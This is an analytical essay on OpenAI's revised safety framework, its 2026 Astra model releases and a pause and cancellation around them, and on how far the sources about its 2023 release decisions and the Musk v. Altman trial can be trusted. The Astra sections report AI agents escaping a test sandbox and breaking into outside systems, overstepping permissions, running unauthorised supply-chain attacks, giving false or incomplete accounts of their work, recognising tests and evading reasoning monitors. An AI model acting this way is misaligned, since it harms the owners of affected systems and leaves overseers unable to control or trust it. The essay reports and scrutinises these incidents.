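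Other changes strengthened the rules. The framework now covers an existing model if a major new feature or a change in how people can use it might push it over a threshold. This closes part of the gap that plugins exposed, but only for severe harms. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Under that rule, Altman and Murati would have had no reason to argue in 2023 about what a lawyer had said. OpenAI also promised to publish the scope of its tests for major releases and its reasons for going ahead, which it had left out of the GPT-4 system card.

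#### If a rival has weaker safeguards

The most disputed addition concerns competitors. When OpenAI announced the revision, it said it might change its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first rigorously confirm that a rival had done this. It would also announce any change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

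A decent argument for the clause is that if a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model mostly inconvenience its honest users. ChatGPT's builders had reasoned in much the same way about GPT-3.5. The argument has the same weakness here, because a popular OpenAI model could give a dangerous ability to people who would never have found the rival's model.

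The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also leaves room for large cuts. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could cut its own to 51% and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk should rule that out, but OpenAI would make that assessment itself while losing customers to a less careful company. In its charter, OpenAI had worried about a race without time for safety precautions, and the clause now sets how far it may relax its safeguards during such a race.

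OpenAI has promised to announce any use of the clause. But rivals can affect a decision even when the clause isn't used, because the Safety Advisory Group considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose when it assesses whether safeguards are good enough.

#### Faster testing

The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after press reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's document partly explains the shorter reviews. The company said it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, so it would run automated tests on every model the framework covers. It would reserve slower "deep dives", such as expert red teaming and laboratory studies, for cases that seemed to need them.

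Much of GPT-4's testing involved people typing questions and reading the answers, and a computer can do some of that overnight, so a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. But an automated test measures what its designers expected, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Experts need time to find capabilities that automated tests miss, and under the new arrangement they get that time mainly when the Safety Advisory Group asks for more evidence.

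### The August pause and the launch of GPT-6 Astra

The rules faced their hardest test in July 2026. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,000 agents were involved, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

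On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. Eleven days later, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training and was moving resources to safety.

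On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. This meant the model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later.

That was compatible with the 2025 rules, which allow a Critical model once suitable safeguards exist. But OpenAI wrote the standard for those safeguards and then judged that it had met it. In April 2025 it had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it announced that Astra had reached that level, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement, so it may not have updated the framework first.

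OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the new model the company's most aligned. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had built a test to see whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was not allowed and took it anyway.

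Both results can be right because the tests were different. AISI also ran its simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards and said the model might have suspected they weren't real. Still, a company relying only on its own test would have thought the problem was nearly solved. AISI tested the model before its public release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the institute's alignment tests, so OpenAI presumably knew about the problem and launched anyway.

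### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" or in how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done.

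GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's explanation that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles and also keep it within its limits. OpenAI abandoned the release because an improvement that customers would have liked came with behaviour the company thought unsafe.

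Commercial and safety interests partly overlapped, since businesses don't want an agent that lies about its work either. But OpenAI could have sold the model with a warning, as it had released GPT-4 with known jailbreaks. Instead it announced the cancellation the day before its developer conference, where it would normally want something new to show.

#### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 didn't come out in October, but they had only OpenAI's explanation of why. The reports contain no scores, and Jain didn't say what standard the model had to meet or how far it fell short. AISI's published figures were for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's promise to publish test results applies to major deployments, not to models it decides not to deploy, so the public may see less evidence when a safety test stops a release than when a model passes.

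It is also unclear which rule stopped the release. Staying within scope isn't one of the capabilities the framework tracks. But OpenAI lists lying to users and trying to escape a container as evidence that a model doesn't reliably follow instructions, and following instructions reliably is one of the safeguards a dangerous model may depend on. GPT-6.1 might therefore have failed under the framework, or executives might have thought it wasn't good enough. The press accounts don't mention the Safety Advisory Group. They show that a bad test result could stop a release when OpenAI's leaders agreed with it, which is easier than stopping one against their wishes.

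On 20 September, a different research model got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause by the count in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned this only on 23 October. In an earlier review, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents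 could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

#### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after the cancellation. The release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

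Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2's limits on cybersecurity requests and conceded that this made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for legitimate security work.

In passages of the system card that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". The problem seems very similar to one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, which had also misreported its work. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. Without scores for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or relaxed its standard for release.

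The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both changes make good test results less reassuring. Outside evaluators gave some help but didn't always agree with OpenAI, whose biological tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements.

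### A standard for the 2023 releases

OpenAI had a planned launch month for GPT-6.1, but testers found a fault, and a named official said that the fault was why the launch wouldn't happen. The model then stayed unreleased. This is fairly modest evidence, and OpenAI could have supplied evidence of this kind for any of its earlier models without revealing a trade secret.

OpenAI's releases through 2023 offer no clear case of a test result changing a launch date. Schulman chose ChatGPT's launch date before the final red teaming, which didn't change it. There is plenty of evidence that GPT-4 was tested, but nobody has published an earlier planned launch date or identified a test result that delayed the release. The delay of GPT-4's image input comes closest, but a chip shortage may also explain it.

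Applying the standard fairly requires allowing for how much had changed since 2022. A faulty release in 2026 could do far more damage, because the Astra models could break into computers, whereas ChatGPT could write a convincing falsehood. OpenAI also decided on GPT-6.1 just after the Hugging Face break-in, when journalists and a government institute were watching closely, while hardly anyone outside the company had known in November 2022 that ChatGPT was about to launch.

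Cancelling was also easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. Its customers lost an upgrade, and rivals gained about two months. When Schulman and Altman decided to release ChatGPT, OpenAI had no public chatbot, and some of its staff feared that another company was about to launch one.

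## How far the sources on the 2023 releases can be trusted

Nobody has explained a 2023 release decision as plainly as OpenAI explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1. Anyone judging the 2023 releases has to rely on company documents, complaints from unnamed employees, books by two reporters and the files from a competitor's lawsuit.

| Type of source | What it can establish | Who has an interest | What is usually missing |
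|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and launch posts | Which tests the developer ran and which faults it found | A company selling the model | Planned dates, cancelled releases and who made the decision |
| Microsoft's public statements | That a review process existed | A company answering a government or an awkward news story | Thresholds, votes and records of skipped reviews |
| Reports with unnamed sources | That some staff objected | People unhappy enough to talk | How many colleagues agreed with them |
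| Reporters' books | The order of events and what people recall of private meetings | Sources who want to come out well | Which source supplied which scene |
| Emails and texts from the lawsuit | What somebody wrote on a given day | The lawyers who picked them | The messages before and after |
| Depositions and trial testimony | What a witness will say under oath | Rivals, shareholders and former colleagues | Most of the transcript, and notes from the time |

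### Company documents

Readers can't tell from the 2023 system cards whether OpenAI refused to release any other models that year, because a model that failed its tests and never came out would have no card.

The cards are most believable where OpenAI admits something awkward. It had no commercial reason to say that forecasters expected a six-month delay to reduce acceleration, or that ARC's test results weren't reliable for the final GPT-4. Claims that make the company look good, such as the six months of safety work, need more support, but only OpenAI has the schedule that could confirm them.

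OpenAI's silence about postponed launches is weak evidence that there weren't any. Since 2023, critics have accused the company of rushing, and a dated message showing that a safety test had delayed GPT-4 would have been a strong rebuttal. But companies rarely publish internal schedules, and they have even less reason to do so during a lawsuit.

A quick statement to a reporter is less reliable than a document that staff spent weeks preparing. Microsoft's first denial about the test in India would probably still stand if the company hadn't checked again.

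### Unnamed employees and the two books

Hao and Warzel interviewed only ten people for their Atlantic article. If just 5% of the staff at a 700-person company were unhappy, that would be 35 people, so ten interviewees could all come from a small unhappy minority.

OpenAI's old exit agreements discouraged public criticism, so the small number of people who complained under their own names is a bad measure of discontent. The agreements also made it fairly reasonable for sources to refuse to be named.

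Karen Hao and Keach Hagey have each written a book about OpenAI, but they work differently. Hao's published reporting on these events relies heavily on employees' accounts, which she uses to describe broad patterns, such as the split between product and safety staff or the strain on the people handling abuse. Her reporting gives a good sense of what the year was like inside the company. It is less useful for explaining why a particular product launched on a particular day, and a claim that two factions existed is hard to disprove.

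Hagey reconstructs particular episodes among executives and directors, which often centre on a document. The Deployment Safety Board's (DSB) records could confirm or refute her report that it had approved one of three GPT-4 features. But very few people witnessed such episodes, so it is harder to tell whether two confirmations are independent.

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* allows a small test of Hagey's method. In it, Sutskever says he didn't speak to her for her March 2025 article on Altman's dismissal and doesn't know who did. He confirmed her claim that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow Altman's replacement, but said she was wrong that he expected employees to cheer the dismissal. Both claims describe his private thoughts, and getting one right without his help is respectable. The mixed result is still a reason to treat descriptions of what people felt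 more cautiously than descriptions of what they did.

### Testimony and documents from Musk v. Altman

The lawsuit made public much that OpenAI and Microsoft would have preferred to keep private. Witnesses could face prosecution for lying, and the other side's lawyers could question them.

Sutskever testified under oath, but almost two years after Altman's dismissal, and he couldn't remember some details. These included exactly what Adam D'Angelo had said when asking him for evidence against Altman, and the name of the law firm that later interviewed him. When Musk's lawyer suggested that he had resigned in May 2024, Sutskever said he didn't remember but that it sounded "within the range".

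The public has only parts of Sutskever's testimony. The plain-text version that circulates online skips from page 132 to page 166, and from page 169 to page 300. On page 168 Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asks why the directors decided to resign and reinstate Altman, and the text breaks off before Sutskever answers. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy complained that many exhibits Molo's side had shown Sutskever had highlighting that wasn't in the originals. Before the trial, the parties filed competing briefs about what jurors would see on Altman's dismissal and AI safety, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

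Sutskever also still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His lawyer wouldn't let him say how much the interest was worth. This gave him a reason to avoid hurting the company, so his accusations against Altman are somewhat more credible because he didn't withdraw them. His admission that he hadn't checked several of them helped OpenAI but embarrassed him, so he was probably telling the truth about that too.

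In *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman Mar 16 2026* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept witnesses out of the courtroom until they had finished testifying. Such rules are usually meant to stop witnesses from fitting their accounts to earlier testimony. This one could do little about the two and a half years of press coverage that witnesses had already been free to read.

After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" and described the case as a battle over character. The closing arguments also focused on credibility. Molo told jurors that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Eddy replied that every other important witness and all the documents corroborated Altman. She overstated this, since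 jurors had watched Murati testify that Altman hadn't told her the truth.

#### What the verdict decided

Fortune (2026) reported that only two of Musk's 26 claims reached the trial and that he dropped his fraud claims just before it began. The two remaining claims were that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust and had unjustly enriched themselves.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict as the court's own the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, so its finding had no legal force until she accepted it.

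Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Because he sued in 2024, the verdict depended on what he knew, or should have known, by about 2021 or 2022. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal article, explains that the verdict form required jurors to skip the remaining questions about a claim once they had found it late. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also didn't reach whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff.

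The verdict doesn't show that OpenAI's safety reviews were adequate or that Altman was honest about them, and no court accepted the testimony against him as true.

#### The appeal

Musk announced within hours that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. An appeal usually has to wait until the whole case is over, and his antitrust and other claims were still before the trial court. On 19 May his lawyers asked for a separate final judgment on the two claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. By mid-August 2026 the court had not entered that judgment and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq.

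An appeal by Musk would be difficult. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge called the time limit a factual question and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Law professor Shubha Ghosh said such findings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*. Even if Musk won on the time limit, a court would still have to decide whether his complaints about OpenAI's mission were justified.

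### How one claim became many reports

The story that Altman wrongly said GPT-4 Turbo had legal clearance to skip the Deployment Safety Board has appeared in Sutskever's memo, The Wall Street Journal, Hagey's book, The New Yorker and coverage of the trial, so a reader could easily count five sources for it.

The chain of sources begins with whatever Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, told Altman. The published source closest to that conversation is Murati, who later got a different answer from Kwon.

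Sutskever then put Murati's screenshots in his memo to the directors under a heading that accused Altman of lying. The screenshots could show that the two men's accounts differed. The heading made the stronger claim that they differed because Altman had lied, and Sutskever had no new evidence for it.

Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever supplied the documentation behind the board's decision, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an automated summary of The Verge's reporting. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, so the two may not be independent sources.

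Coverage of the trial then added another layer of secondhand reporting. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, a reposted news article, takes her testimony from The Verge and the model's name from The New Yorker. The article isn't wrong, but it adds no evidence. Sutskever's deposition, in which OpenAI's own lawyer asked him about GPT-4 Turbo, is better evidence for the model's name.

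All of these reports may rely on Murati alone for the claim that Kwon disagreed with Altman. Her testimony still improved the evidence, because the public had mostly read her story in other people's words until she told it herself under oath, including that she had checked with Kwon. *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), a copy of The Verge's report, says the lawyer's question began "As you understand it". Her answer of "No" is therefore evidence of what she believed about Altman's honesty, but it can't establish what he intended.

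Sutskever also thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished memo. If so, she had read his version of her story before she testified, and the agreement between their accounts is weak evidence. A statement from Kwon would be stronger evidence than another article, although he still works for Altman and would have reasons to be careful.

### The documents that would settle most

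| Document | What it could settle | Whether it exists | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSB minutes and decisions | Which releases it reviewed, and whether anyone overruled it | At least some records existed in 2022, when Toner checked the GPT-4 approvals | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Launch calendars with reasons for changes | Whether a safety finding moved a date | Unconfirmed | OpenAI, if it kept them |
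| Sutskever's full memo on Altman | How many of his complaints concerned safety reviews | Yes, as Exhibit 19 in his deposition | Lawyers for the parties |
| Sutskever's memo on Brockman | Whether Brockman had any part in disputes over reviews | Yes | Sutskever's lawyers, among others |
| WilmerHale's full findings | Whether the firm thought Altman had misled directors about the DSB | Reportedly never written down | Taylor and Summers heard them, and the firm may have notes |

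The minutes and the calendars would be the most valuable, especially together. If the DSB objected to a GPT-4 feature and somebody moved the launch the next day, that would be strong evidence that the objection caused the change. Either document alone could mislead, because a calendar might give "not ready" as the reason for a delay that a safety objection caused, and the minutes might record an objection that had no effect on the date.

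Sutskever's memo would probably tell us less about the releases, because much of it is second-hand and concerns how Altman managed people. It is also the least secret item on the list. Semafor noted that reporters at The New Yorker drew on memos that Sutskever and Dario Amodei had compiled. Publishing the full memo would mainly let readers see which screenshots supported which accusation and read the surrounding messages.

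The lack of a written report from WilmerHale matters less than it might seem, because OpenAI presumably still has most of the documents the firm reviewed, and a new investigator could start with them.

A document can also stay hidden because nobody asked for it. At the end of Sutskever's deposition, Molo complained that he had never received the memo about Brockman. Sutskever's lawyer answered that Musk's side had known about it for some time and never requested it.

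The rest of the lawsuit may reveal little about safety reviews. Musk's remaining claims are mostly about competition, including whether OpenAI restricted its investors from backing rivals and whether its exclusive deals with Microsoft were lawful. His lawyers therefore have much more reason to request the Microsoft contracts than the DSB's minutes. MLex (2026) reported that in July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the outstanding claims. The talks are confidential, and Proctor will tell the court only whether they took place and whether they resolved the case. If the parties settle, OpenAI will no longer have to produce documents for this lawsuit.
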